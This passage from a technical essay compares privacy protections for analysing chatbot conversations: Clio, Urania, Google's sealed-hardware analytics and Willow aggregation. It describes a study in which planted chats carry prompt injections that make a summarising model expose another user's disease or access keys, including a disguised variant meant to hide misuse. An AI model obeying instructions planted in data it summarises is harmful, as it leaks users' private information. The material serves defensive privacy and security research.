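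In another test, the attack extracted a different kind of secret, access keys, from 56 of 100 chats about building an app. Those chats included a request for the model to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made extraction easier. All the target chats in the study were synthetic, and Annamalai and colleagues didn't attack Anthropic's live system.

### Could anyone do this in practice?

Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic, which acknowledged the risk from such attacks and commented on how feasible this one was. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive details and tighter access to the system. Anthropic argues in its appendix that an attacker wouldn't know a study's questions or dates until it was over. The planted chats would also have to be picked in a random sample from a very large number of conversations, form a tight cluster, and pass automated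 and human review. Anthropic considers this possible but "far out of proportion to the reward".

Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit doesn't rule out their attack. Outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design in advance and have reasons to plant chats. Users' privacy would then depend mainly on how hard it is to insert many conversations, possibly millions, which malicious groups reportedly do routinely. The rival laboratories' fraudulent accounts show that this is possible, though Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences have cut the data such campaigns collect by 90% to 99%.

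A rough calculation shows how much sampling protects Maria. Suppose Clio draws 250,000 conversations from a made-up total of 100 million during the study period. Each conversation has a 1 in 400 chance of being included, so the attacker has to plant about 19,600 chats to get 49 into the sample. Maria's chat still has only a 1 in 400 chance of being included. Even at the 2% success rate from the test with 100,000 chats, the attacker's overall chance of learning her disease is about 1 in 20,000.

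For an occasional research release, Anthropic is therefore probably right that hardly anyone would go to this trouble to learn one person's diagnosis. The argument is weaker for a developer that looks for jailbreaks every week in a 10% sample, because the attacker needs only about 490 planted chats, Maria's chat has a 1 in 10 chance of being drawn, and everyone knows another analysis is coming.

### What a random sample protects

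Sampling could give Clio's counts a formal privacy guarantee if Anthropic changed how it groups the chats. Suppose it sorted each chat into a category without looking at the others, counted one chat per person, sampled each person independently with 10% probability, and published only counts of at least 50. The counts would then have ε = 0.2 and δ below 10⁻⁸ by the sample-and-threshold theorem. Planted chats wouldn't weaken this guarantee, as long as the attacker didn't know which of them were sampled.

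The guarantee doesn't cover a summary that a model writes after reading the sampled chats. The attacker no longer has to match the minimum cluster size exactly, because if they plant 1,000 chats, about 100 enter the sample and the cluster is large enough with or without Maria's. Her chat has a 10% chance of being drawn. If it is, her description has about an even chance of being among the 50 that the summarising model is given at random from the cluster. If the attack always works once the model has her description, the risk of exposure is about 5%. A summary that reveals her disease would hardly ever appear without her data, so δ has to be about 0.05, which is five million times the 10⁻⁸ in the worked design.

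Raising the minimum cluster size helps only modestly with this. With a minimum of 500, the model would read at most a tenth of the cluster, so it would have at most a one in ten chance of reading Maria's description. The attacker would also need about ten times as many planted chats as with a minimum of 50. A higher minimum helps far more with counts. Adding noise to the cluster sizes wouldn't protect the summaries, since the model would still read the same descriptions.

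Prompt injections could also help people hide misuse. Annamalai and colleagues tried a disguised version of their attack in which most summaries looked like harmless requests and didn't mention the target's age, gender or symptoms. With Claude models, it still revealed the disease for 25 of 100 targets. They didn't test whether people who share a jailbreak could disguise their own cluster in the same way, but a developer that relies on model-written summaries should expect such attempts.

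To protect the text as well as the counts, the developer has to keep raw descriptions away from the model that writes the summaries. The developer can label each chat separately, count the labels privately, and show the model only the labels whose counts are high enough. The post-processing rule then covers the summary, and a prompt injection in one chat can't expose what somebody else wrote, though it can still falsify that chat's own label. Urania does something similar with keywords instead of labels.

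## Urania: differentially private summaries of chatbot conversations

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), presented at the language-modeling conference COLM, describes Google's attempt to write summaries like Clio's with a differential privacy guarantee that covers the text as well as the counts. The model that writes the summaries receives only a few keywords for each cluster, never the conversations or descriptions of them. Random noise protects the choice of those keywords.

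### From conversations to keywords

A language model first summarizes each conversation separately, in one sentence of at most 20 words. Software then turns that sentence into an embedding.

A differentially private version of k-means, a standard clustering method, then chooses the cluster centres, adding enough noise to limit how much any one conversation can affect them. The software assigns each conversation to its nearest centre, so once the centres are fixed, Maria's chat can't change which cluster anyone else's chat is in.

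Next, the software adds noise to the number of conversations in each cluster and skips the clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold. From each remaining cluster it draws up to m conversations at random. A model reads the one-sentence summary of each drawn conversation and picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The software counts the picks for every keyword on the list, adds noise to each count and keeps the few keywords with the highest noisy counts. A model turns those keywords into a topic name of up to ten words and a two-sentence description.

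One conversation can change five keyword counts, so the noise has to be five times as large as for a single count. If the keyword counts have an ε of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 7. With 200 keywords, the highest noisy count among those that nobody in the cluster used will typically be about 25. A keyword therefore has to come from more than about 25 of the sampled conversations to stand out reliably. An empty cluster can also pass the size threshold by chance, in which case Urania picks keywords at random and its report describes a topic that nobody discussed.

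### How the privacy losses add up

Liu and colleagues prove that Urania's total ε is the sum of three parts:

ε = ε_c + ε_size + ε_hist

Urania's privacy parameters cover the cluster centres, the cluster sizes and the keyword counts. The keyword counts add ε_hist to the total ε only once, even with thousands of clusters, because each conversation belongs to just one cluster. The clustering also has a small δ.

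By the post-processing rule, writing the summaries adds nothing to the total privacy loss, because the model's only input is a list of keywords that is already differentially private. The model never receives the text of Maria's chat, so planted instructions like those used against Clio can't make it repeat the chat.

The formula assumes that the keyword list already exists. If the developer builds the list from the same private conversations, that step is another analysis of the data, with its own ε, which was 1 in the experiments.

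### Who chooses the keywords

A summary can only be as specific as the keyword list allows. One user in the test data asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. A non-private version of the system filed this under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suggest that "Russian" may not have been on the list. A new jailbreak that is missing from the list could likewise be filed under a category that doesn't identify it.

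They tried four ways of building the list:

- **From word frequencies.** TF-IDF, a standard formula, picks words that are common in one conversation but rare in the others. Since this compares conversations with each other, the software adds noise to the number of conversations that contain each word. It then uses partition selection to keep only keywords that many conversations share. This method is differentially private.
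- **From a model's suggestions.** A model suggests three to five keywords for each conversation separately, and partition selection again removes the rare ones. This is differentially private too.
- **From public data.** A model builds the list from WildChat. This costs the developer's own users no privacy, because it doesn't touch their conversations, but it gives no protection to the people whose chats are in the public dataset.
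- **From both.** A model starts with the public list and suggests additions after reading private conversations. Partition selection decides which additions are safe to keep.

In the combined method, as the paper describes it, the model receives several private conversations at once, so Maria's chat could change the keywords it generates for other people's chats. The privacy guarantee holds only if the noise is large enough to cover everything that one group of conversations can add.

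A public list can't include the name of a jailbreak that appeared last week, but the private methods can find it if enough people use it. With five keywords per conversation, ε = 1 and the worked design's δ of 10⁻⁸, the paper's formula gives a keyword from about 90 conversations about an even chance of passing.

In Urania, partition selection on the model's suggested keywords leaves several thousand, and a model then cuts these to about 200, with instructions to favour common and representative words. It would probably drop a keyword for a jailbreak used in a few hundred conversations and keep words like "Python". The longer list would be better for finding misuse. Partition selection has already made it private, so staff can read all of it, or have a model pick out the words that suggest misuse, without increasing ε.

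### How much detail is left

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They compared its summaries with those of Simple-Clio, their own simplified version of Clio. In the table, the total ε includes 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list. Topic coverage is the share of Simple-Clio's topics that Urania also found. The last column shows how often a model picked Urania's summary of a conversation over Simple-Clio's.

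| ε for centres | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Topic coverage | Urania preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% | 64% |

Coverage was 91% without noise, so most of the loss comes from the privacy protection. The loss is severe even at values of ε that protect people very weakly. For example, a total ε of 17 allows the probability of an output to grow by a factor of 24 million.

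The main problem is the private clustering. As ε falls, it finds fewer usable centres and puts many of them far from any conversation. The number of clusters dropped from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to about 300 at the strongest. Moving from the weakest setting to the next weakest reduced the number of summaries by 11% but topic coverage by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, though they couldn't tell which. If it leaves out unusual conversations, misuse would be among the first topics missing from the summaries.

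With ε set to 8 for the centres and 4 for the keyword counts, the list built from a model's suggestions gave the highest coverage, at 59%, compared with 51% for the public list and 45% for the combined one.

The model's preference for Urania's summaries is hard to interpret. It was as strong when Urania found 8% of the topics as when it found 72%, so it is a poor measure of what the report misses. When a model scored each summary on its own, from 1 to 5, both systems averaged less than 1.4. Knop and Liu report that the model preferred Urania up to 70% of the time, the result for the combined keyword list, and suggest that general keywords make the summaries more focused. Liu and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, saying that human readers might notice the lost detail better than a model does.

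*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports a later comparison that was less favourable to Urania, in which an AI agent had to answer specific questions about a set of conversations using only what each private system had released. On WildChat, the agent answered 6% of the questions correctly with Urania's output at ε = 1, and 7% at ε = 5 and ε = 10. It answered between 53% and 63% correctly with SHIP, which sorts conversations into detailed categories and releases an artificial table with similar statistics. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that SHIP was designed for this kind of question and Urania for open-ended exploration. Still, raising ε from 1 to 10 hardly helped Urania on WildChat, which suggests that short cluster summaries leave out details an analyst would need, however little noise is added.

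### The privacy test

Liu and colleagues also tried to detect whether a particular conversation was in the data. They generated 99 ordinary conversations and one sensitive conversation about health, and ran each system 200 times, including the sensitive conversation in half of the runs. Their detector measured how close the sensitive conversation was to the most similar summary in the output.

Knop and Liu report the result as an AUC, the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a random run with the sensitive conversation than to one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. The detector reached 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against Simple-Clio. They call this difference evidence of "significantly stronger protection", but with 100 runs of each kind, chance alone typically moves an AUC by about 0.04, so the two results are too close to show a difference.

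The test also used a weak attack, a detector that barely worked even against Simple-Clio, which leaves out Clio's minimum cluster size and privacy audit. Urania ran at ε = 21, where the formal guarantee gives almost no protection, so a low AUC mostly shows that the detector was poor. Annamalai and colleagues ran a harder test on a simplified Urania. They found that at ε = 25 it made extracted medical details much less reliable than Clio did, but at ε = 50 an attacker could still extract some details with confidence.

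### Does the sampling inside Urania help?

Urania draws a random sample of conversations from each cluster before it counts keywords, but its stated guarantee includes no privacy gain from the sampling. The sampling can lower ε_hist in large clusters, as one might expect from the amplification theorem, but it makes the guarantee worse in others because the number of conversations drawn is fixed. The following calculation is not in the paper.

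Suppose Maria's cluster has n conversations and the software draws m of them, so that her chat has a chance of q = m/n of being in the sample. If it is in, it takes the place of somebody else's. The counts can lose five picks from the other conversation and gain five from hers, so ten counts change, while the noise covers only five. The ratio between the two probabilities can then reach e^(2ε_hist). If her chat is not in the sample, the draw looks the same as it would without her. Putting the two cases together gives

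ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^(2ε_hist) − 1))

With ε_hist = 1, the results are:

| Share of the cluster drawn | ε′ with a fixed number of conversations | ε′ with independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 27% | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 1.43 | 0.62 |
| 99% | 1.99 | 0.99 |

Sampling reduces Maria's privacy loss as long as the software draws less than about 27% of the cluster. Above that, her loss is larger than if the software had used every conversation. For other values of ε_hist, the threshold is 1/(e^(ε_hist) + 1). If the whole cluster fits in the sample, her chat displaces no other conversation and ε′ equals ε_hist.

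A guarantee must hold for every dataset, including one with a cluster just larger than m, so the keyword part of the total should be close to 2ε_hist. The published proof does not account for this. Correcting it raises the total from 5 to about 6 for the strictest setting in the experiments.

A simple fix is for the software to include each conversation independently, with a probability based on the cluster's noisy size, which is already private. This restores the original ε_hist for every cluster. To claim a smaller value, the developer would have to cap the probability, since the guarantee must use the highest probability. But the reduction would apply only to the keyword counts, because the clustering and the cluster sizes use every conversation. At the strictest setting, a 10% cap would lower the total ε only from 5 to 4.16.

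Sampling before the first step works much better because amplification then applies to the whole analysis. If the developer draws 1% of conversations independently and runs every step on them, including building the keyword list, a total ε of 5 falls to 0.91.

### Urania on real Gemini conversations

Google has since used Urania on its own users' data. Mikhail Pravilov, an engineer on the company's anonymisation team, gave a talk about it in June 2026 at PEPR, a conference on privacy engineering. The abstract for the talk, *A DP Framework for Gaining Insights into AI Chatbot Use* (Pravilov, 2026), lists practical uses, limitations and operational challenges as topics but gives no figures.

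A November 2026 study by Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation*, analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people had created or edited images. The researchers sampled conversations independently and report a total ε of at most 0.04, with δ = 0, but they don't give the sampling rate. By the amplification theorem, an analysis with ε = 1 would need a sample of about 2.4% of conversations to reach 0.04, and one with ε = 5 would need about one conversation in 3,600.

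The summaries could be surprisingly specific. One cluster was titled "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores". As an extra precaution, Tucker-Ray and colleagues dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. They couldn't check the labels against the conversations, so they treat the results as a rough guide.

With δ = 0, anyone looking for new jailbreaks cannot learn a newly invented name from the report. If a word could appear only because somebody had typed it, its probability of appearing is zero when nobody has. Each person who types it can multiply that probability by at most e^ε, so it stays at zero however many people use the word. The keywords must therefore come from a source other than the private conversations. A new trend can still show up as an unusual combination of listed words, as the convenience-store title may have done.

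### People with hundreds of conversations

Urania's privacy unit is one conversation. Knop and Liu describe ε as a limit on the influence of "any single user's contributions", but this is true only for people with a single conversation. For someone with 300 conversations, the strictest setting in the original experiments (ε = 5) adds up to 1,500, which is effectively no protection. Even the image study's ε of 0.04 adds up to 12 for that person, and to 3 for someone with 75 conversations.

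Liu and colleagues leave protecting all of a user's conversations together to future work. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, points out that one person's conversations can affect both the clustering and the counts in several clusters, so Urania has no fixed limit on each person's influence. Razeghi's system, DP-SPIN, adds up everything a user contributes and scales the total down to a fixed maximum before adding noise. But DP-SPIN measures only concepts chosen in advance, so it can't discover new ones.

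The simplest fix for Urania is to include at most one conversation per person, as in the worked design, so that the existing guarantee covers everything that person has written. This would also make the cluster sizes more useful to a safety team. Tucker-Ray and colleagues did not know which conversations came from the same user, and in data like theirs, a program that sends one template 10,000 times looks like 10,000 people.

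### Looking for misuse with Urania

Liu and colleagues give detecting uses that violate safety policies as a reason to build such a system, and Knop and Liu also mention enforcing those policies, but neither group tested this. The paper's interface shows a broad category called "AI Ethics, Harmful Content, and Societal Impact", but the evaluation doesn't measure how much of the harmful content Urania found. The image study doesn't cover misuse either.

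Urania would probably miss most jailbreak templates if a developer ran it on all conversations. Suppose 600,000 conversations are grouped into 300 clusters, roughly the number the strictest setting produced, so that the average cluster has 2,000 conversations. If 100 people use the same template and all land in one such cluster, they make up 5% of it, and more common topics will usually supply the top keywords. The template's wording is lost anyway, because the first step reduces each conversation to one sentence. That step is also instructed to ignore conversations that aren't in English, although at least one exchange of greetings in Portuguese ended up in a cluster about travel assistants.

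A developer could make Urania more likely to reveal misuse by running it only on conversations flagged by a fixed misuse filter. Harmless topics would no longer crowd out harmful ones, and the keyword list could consist mostly of words about misuse. The privacy guarantee would still hold as long as each conversation's flag depended only on that conversation. This version could reveal new kinds of misuse that people describe in many different words, which exact matching can't group. For templates that people copy closely, the worked design's noisy count is far more sensitive, needing only about 19 users at ε = 1. It can also report the wording itself.

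## Google's systems: analysis without readable central logs

Urania limits what a report reveals about people's conversations, but not who can open the conversations. Google has other systems to restrict that access, which it built for data on phones, such as voice transcripts and typed words. They process the data in a trusted execution environment, which is sealed hardware that runs published code. The processor encrypts the program's memory so that the machine's operator cannot read the data. It can also sign a statement of exactly which program it is running, which is called attestation.

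### From a phone to a published total

Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe Google's system for analysing free text. An upload goes through these steps:

1. The phone selects the data for a particular analysis and fetches an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in a trusted execution environment.
2. The phone checks that a public log contains both the key service's software and the access policy, a list of the programs that may process the data. If either is missing, it sends nothing.
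3. The phone encrypts the data, attaches the policy and uploads it to Google's servers.
4. Google's ordinary software, which can't decrypt anything, passes the upload to a program in another trusted execution environment. The key service gives that program a decryption key only if the policy lists it.
5. A small language model reads this one upload and answers a question about it, such as what topic it covers. The software then resets the model, so nothing from one upload can affect the label on the next.
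6. The program caps what each upload adds to the counts, adds up the labels and adds noise. If the labels don't come from a fixed list, it also drops those with low noisy counts. Only these totals leave the sealed hardware.

The last two steps closely resemble the worked design, which labels each person's data separately and then uses noisy threshold release.

### What Google collects and what it can read

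In federated analysis, raw data usually stays on the phone. In this system, whole transcripts leave the phone and Google stores them in encrypted form. The data is "not centralised" in the sense that no readable copy exists outside the phone and the sealed hardware. Cheu and colleagues prefer this to labelling transcripts on the phone because the models that fit on phones are less capable and can slow the device down.

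The policy fixes ε, δ and the number of times the software may use each upload. Without a limit on reuse, Google could run the same count 100 times and average the results. At ε = 1, the noise in a single count has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Averaging would reduce that to about 0.14, which is small enough to show whether a particular upload was included. The key service stores its record of past uses with the decryption keys, so wiping the record would also destroy the keys.

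The policy doesn't have to specify in advance which question the model answers, because the noise protects the answers to any question. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) note in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* that even a question designed to single out one user would not reveal that user's answer. A developer looking for misuse could therefore ask about a new jailbreak technique as soon as it heard of one, without every phone having to accept a new policy.

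A phone can check that Google has published the code, but not that the code is correct. Outsiders can rebuild the programs from the source and compare them with the log, and the protection depends partly on someone doing this and reading the code carefully. The design also assumes that the chip's manufacturer, such as AMD or Intel, isn't helping Google break the seal.

### Topics in voice recordings

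Google uses the system for Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones that records speech, transcribes it and writes summaries. The app's developers wanted to know whether people used it for reminders, notes to themselves or business meetings. According to Lagzdin and Ramage, the analysis covers some of the transcripts from users who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting.

Tandon reported in a 2026 talk, *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, that the labelling model is Gemma 3 4B, an openly available model with about four billion parameters. Google runs the model only on ordinary processors, in batches of up to about 100,000 inputs, and uses ε = 1 for discovering labels. Speed and memory are the main obstacles to larger batches and to models with more than 20 billion parameters, so Google is working on sealed versions of the faster chips it uses for AI.

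A batch of 100,000 would hold 1% of the worked design's ten million users. With noise and a secret draw, analysis of that sample could detect a template with 355 users. But in Google's system, ordinary software passes the uploads along, so Google could learn whose are in the batch. If it did, amplification would give no protection from Google, and the smallest detectable template at the same ε would have about 1,870 users. The sealed program could restore the secrecy by drawing the sample itself from a larger set of uploads.

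Recorder's opt-in setting also works better for topic statistics than for finding misuse. People who use jailbreaks may leave it off, and anyone who modifies the app can stop it from uploading anything.

### A random sample that sets the caps

This system uses sampling to help set the cap on what each upload adds to the counts, not to provide privacy. An analyst who can't see the data may not know what cap is sensible.

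If the analyst doesn't know how many topics a typical upload contains, the system can choose the cap automatically. It flips a weighted coin for each upload to pick a small random subset, then uses a differentially private method to estimate the 83rd percentile of the number of topics per upload in that subset. This estimate becomes the cap for counting topics in the remaining uploads. The system makes the subset large enough that the estimate has a 90% chance of lying between the 73rd and 93rd percentiles of all uploads.

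The program uses Maria's upload either to set the cap or to produce the counts, never both, so each part can use the full ε and the total for her is still ε. If the program used every upload for both, it would have to split ε between the two parts.

By the paper's formulas, choosing one cap at ε = 1 takes about 5,000 uploads, or 5% of a batch of 100,000. With the worked design's cutoff for one item per person, setting aside 5% of people to choose the cap raises the detection size from 19 to about 20. Using half of the ε instead would raise it to 37.

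The split gives no privacy amplification, because every upload is used in one of the two analyses. The split also doesn't have to be secret, because the noise in whichever analysis uses Maria's upload already gives her the full guarantee.

### Fabricated uploads

Cheu and colleagues show how choosing the cap without noise could leak private information. Suppose an attacker knows that Maria's upload contains either one ordinary topic or that topic plus an embarrassing one. The attacker mixes her encrypted upload with 82 fabricated ones that contain one topic and 17 that contain two. Sorted by number of topics, hers is the 83rd of 100, so the exact 83rd percentile shows whether she has one topic or two. Hiding the cap wouldn't help, because the amount of noise in the report depends on it, and the attacker can work out roughly how much was added by using the known contents of the fabricated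 uploads.

They plan to add an optional minimum count, so that a result is released only if at least k devices contributed to it. But fake uploads can make a group look larger than it is, so they consider this rule suitable only for customers who trust the system's operator. By default, they assume the operator may be the attacker. The sealed hardware doesn't stop the operator from sending fake uploads, since doing so doesn't require reading anyone else's. Differential privacy still protects Maria, even if every other upload is fake.

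### One upload at a time, and leaks through the hardware

Lagzdin and Ramage, like Tandon, describe the Recorder guarantee as "user-level", but the privacy unit in the paper is one upload. The two are equivalent only if each person sends one upload in the period the guarantee covers. An analyst who wants a weekly guarantee for each user has to make sure every phone uploads only once a week.

Cheu and colleagues plan to let phones attach an identifier inside the encrypted part of each upload. The sealed program could then apply one cap to all of a person's uploads for the week, without exposing the identifier to Google's ordinary software. Recorder may not need this if each phone uploads on a schedule, but a chatbot would need something like it because people start conversations whenever they like.

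They also acknowledge that the system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, which are clues such as the length of encrypted data, the time a program takes or the way it uses memory. For example, someone watching the servers might recognise an unusually long jailbreak template from the size of its upload, unless the phone pads every upload to the same length.

Mistakes in the surrounding software can also expose the sealed data. The security firm Trail of Bits examined a similar system before Meta launched it for AI features in WhatsApp. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several vulnerabilities that compromised the app's privacy model, all of which Meta has since patched. The firm warns that any input that attestation doesn't cover can become a vulnerability if the program trusts it without checking. Adding noise to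 the final totals wouldn't help against a flaw that exposes the uploads.

### New words for Gboard

Zhu and colleagues designed TrieHH to find words that many people type but that are missing from a phone's dictionary. Google has to do this for its keyboard, Gboard, in more than 900 languages without learning anyone's private words.

In Google's earlier system, LDP-TrieHH, each phone already added noise to its data before sending it. As Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) report in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, this gave a strong guarantee for the published words, but only ε = 10 per device per day against a server that looked at individual reports. At that ε, a report can be up to about 22,000 times as likely to come from one device's data as from another's. The search took weeks and often found nothing new in languages with few users.

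The replacement sends data through sealed hardware in the same way as the Recorder analysis, but it needs no language model because words can be counted directly. Each phone stores typed words that aren't in its dictionary and uploads them encrypted. The sealed program limits how many words each phone can contribute, counts them, adds noise to the counts and reports only the words whose noisy counts pass a threshold. In two days, it found 3,600 Indonesian words that Gboard had been missing.

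The new guarantee is ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, per device per week, and it applies even against Google as long as the sealed hardware works. But simple addition gives a total ε of about 57 for a year of weekly reports.

Van Overveldt and Ramage explain that the noise limits any one device's influence on the word list. They don't compare adding noise with taking a noise-free sample, but the calculations for the worked design suggest why Google would choose noise. Once a trusted program can count everyone's data, leaving out the noise mainly makes rare items harder to find. A noise-free design would also have to keep the draw secret from Google, which runs the servers and could add its own uploads.

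Encryption also removes TrieHH's reason for voting one letter at a time, so the sealed program can count whole words in a single pass.

### Sums that no server can take apart

In these systems, anyone who breaks into the sealed hardware can read the uploads. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) expect researchers to keep finding side channels in such hardware, so they propose a second layer of protection. Phones encrypt their data so that a server can add up the contributions without decrypting any of them, even inside the sealed hardware.

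Their announcement, from May 2026, leaves out most of the mathematics. An earlier paper that they wrote with several other Google researchers, Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024), in *Willow*, explains a protocol of this kind. Each phone turns its data into a list of numbers x and encrypts the list with a fresh key k. Adding two encrypted lists gives the encrypted sum of the lists, under the sum of the keys:

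Enc(x₁, k₁) + Enc(x₂, k₂) = Enc(x₁ + x₂, k₁ + k₂)

The phone also encrypts its key k so that only a committee can decrypt it. The committee may consist of other users' phones, and it has 100 members in the paper's experiments. The server adds up the encrypted lists and, separately, the encrypted keys. The committee helps the server decrypt only the sum of the keys, which the server can use to decrypt the sum of the lists but not any individual list.

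Each member of the committee creates one share of the decryption key, so no single member holds the whole key. The members also split their shares among themselves so that the others can finish if some phones go offline. This is secure as long as fewer than half of the members cooperate with an attacker.

A dishonest server could still ask the committee to decrypt a "sum" that contains only Maria's key. Verifiers, who may be members of the same committee, check that the total includes every contribution the server has listed exactly once. A dishonest phone could also copy the other phones' encrypted keys and send their negative sum as its own, cancelling them out and exposing the next person's key. Each phone must therefore prove that it knows the key it sent, without revealing it. In *WillowFold*, Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026) found a gap in Willow's security proof and showed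 that these proofs need a stronger property to rule out the attack. Their version also reduces the committee's work, and a check on eight million phones takes less than a second.

An attacker who controls every other phone in the sum can still subtract their contributions and recover Maria's data. *Willow* proposes differential privacy as a remedy. In the system that Gascón and Raykova describe, the committee helps the server unlock only a total that already has noise added, so the server never sees the exact sum. They don't give a value for ε.

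Google plans to use this system to measure how well Android's safety classifiers work. The classifiers run on people's phones using a system service called SafetyCore. According to Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore*, this service powers the Sensitive Content Warnings in the company's messaging app. The phones will contribute data about the classifiers' performance, such as how often an alert was correct, but the messages and images will stay on the phones. A developer could learn that a filter works badly on certain kinds of content, but couldn't see examples of what it missed.

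The protocol adds up lists of a fixed length, so the meaning of each position must be set before the phones send anything. If each position stood for one known jailbreak, the sum would show roughly how many people used each one. In *Willow*'s tests, a list with 100,000 positions required an upload of less than 500 kilobytes and about 0.4 seconds of server computation per phone. For ten million phones, that is less than five terabytes of data and about 1,100 hours of computation.

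A new template has no position of its own. Phones could use a hash to assign unknown prompts to positions, and a high count at one position would suggest that many people's prompts have something in common, but the sum wouldn't contain the text. The server also can't run a language model on the uploads, because it never decrypts them one at a time, so phones have to do any labelling. The system is therefore suitable for tracking known misuse and measuring filters, but finding new templates requires something like the Gboard or Recorder design.

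### What a hosted chatbot would have to change

Gboard works without Google's servers reading what people type, but a hosted chatbot's model has to process every prompt to answer it. If the developer sent encrypted copies of the prompts to a sealed counting program but kept readable copies in its ordinary logs, its users would have no more protection from the developer than before.

The model itself would therefore have to run in sealed hardware. Ten consultants from the security firm NCC Group reviewed Private AI Compute, a Google service that runs its Gemini models this way. Their report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), concludes that any practical AI model will have to work on unencrypted data for the foreseeable future, because methods that compute on encrypted data are many orders of magnitude too slow. The consultants judge that Google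 has protected users well against rogue employees, but that Google as an organisation could still choose to expose the data, because it designs the AI chips and controls the central system that determines which servers are trusted.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that the service discards prompts when a user's session ends and that analytics go through the same kind of sealed, differentially private pipeline as in Recorder. To search for misuse, the developer would have to label each prompt before the service deleted it. To look back over three months, as in the worked design, the developer would also have to keep the labels encrypted, under a policy that let only the counting program read them.

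Counting people would be harder than counting prompts. To protect users, Private AI Compute hides their network addresses and uses anonymous tokens, so prompts arrive without the sender's identity. Without that identity, the counting program can't cap what each person contributes. The identifier that Cheu and colleagues plan could solve this if the phone sent it inside the encrypted prompt, where only the sealed program could use it.

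The developer couldn't look up who had sent a template that appeared in the report, but it could still add the template to a filter inside the sealed hardware or use it to train the next model to refuse it.

### Abuse monitoring when the provider cannot read prompts

Ordinary chatbot providers rely on being able to read at least some prompts. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes using classifiers, reasoning models, matching against known material and human review. According to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, Google may log a customer's prompts for up to 90 days if automated filters find something suspicious. Private inference services, which run models in sealed hardware so that the provider can't read the prompts, have to replace at least the human review.

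One option is to do all the checking on sealed servers. In Private AI Compute, a separate set of these servers checks each response against Google's policies before the user receives it. Meta goes further in hiding the results in its system for WhatsApp. According to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*, that system also runs private chats with Meta's AI assistant. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) says that neither Meta nor WhatsApp can observe anything that would let them infer a classifier's output, including the amount of data passing between servers. A filter can then block a harmful request without Meta learning from such signals that somebody made one.

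Tinfoil, a company that sells access to AI models in sealed hardware, has a system that releases slightly more information. Software inside the hardware checks responses in the company's chat app against part of its usage rules. According to Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ*, if the software finds a violation, the company receives a flag and the conversation's identifier, which it can link to the user's account. It doesn't receive the text or the type of violation. Tinfoil doesn't monitor requests sent through its API.

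Those flags could help Tinfoil find an account that keeps breaking the rules. They couldn't show that 500 accounts are copying the same jailbreak, because a flag for that jailbreak looks the same as any other flag. A sealed program could separately release noisy counts of templates that pass a threshold. Tinfoil would need to include these counts in the privacy guarantee and explain them to its users, who currently expect only one flag per conversation to leave the hardware.

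OpenAI is also exploring this kind of monitoring. Tetali, who leads the company's Private Stack team, argues in the abstract for a 2026 talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, that sealed hardware and encryption can support strong safeguards without making routine human access the default. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges. Appeals are difficult because if a filter wrongly flags Maria's account and nobody at the company can read her conversation, she may have to reveal it to get the decision reversed.
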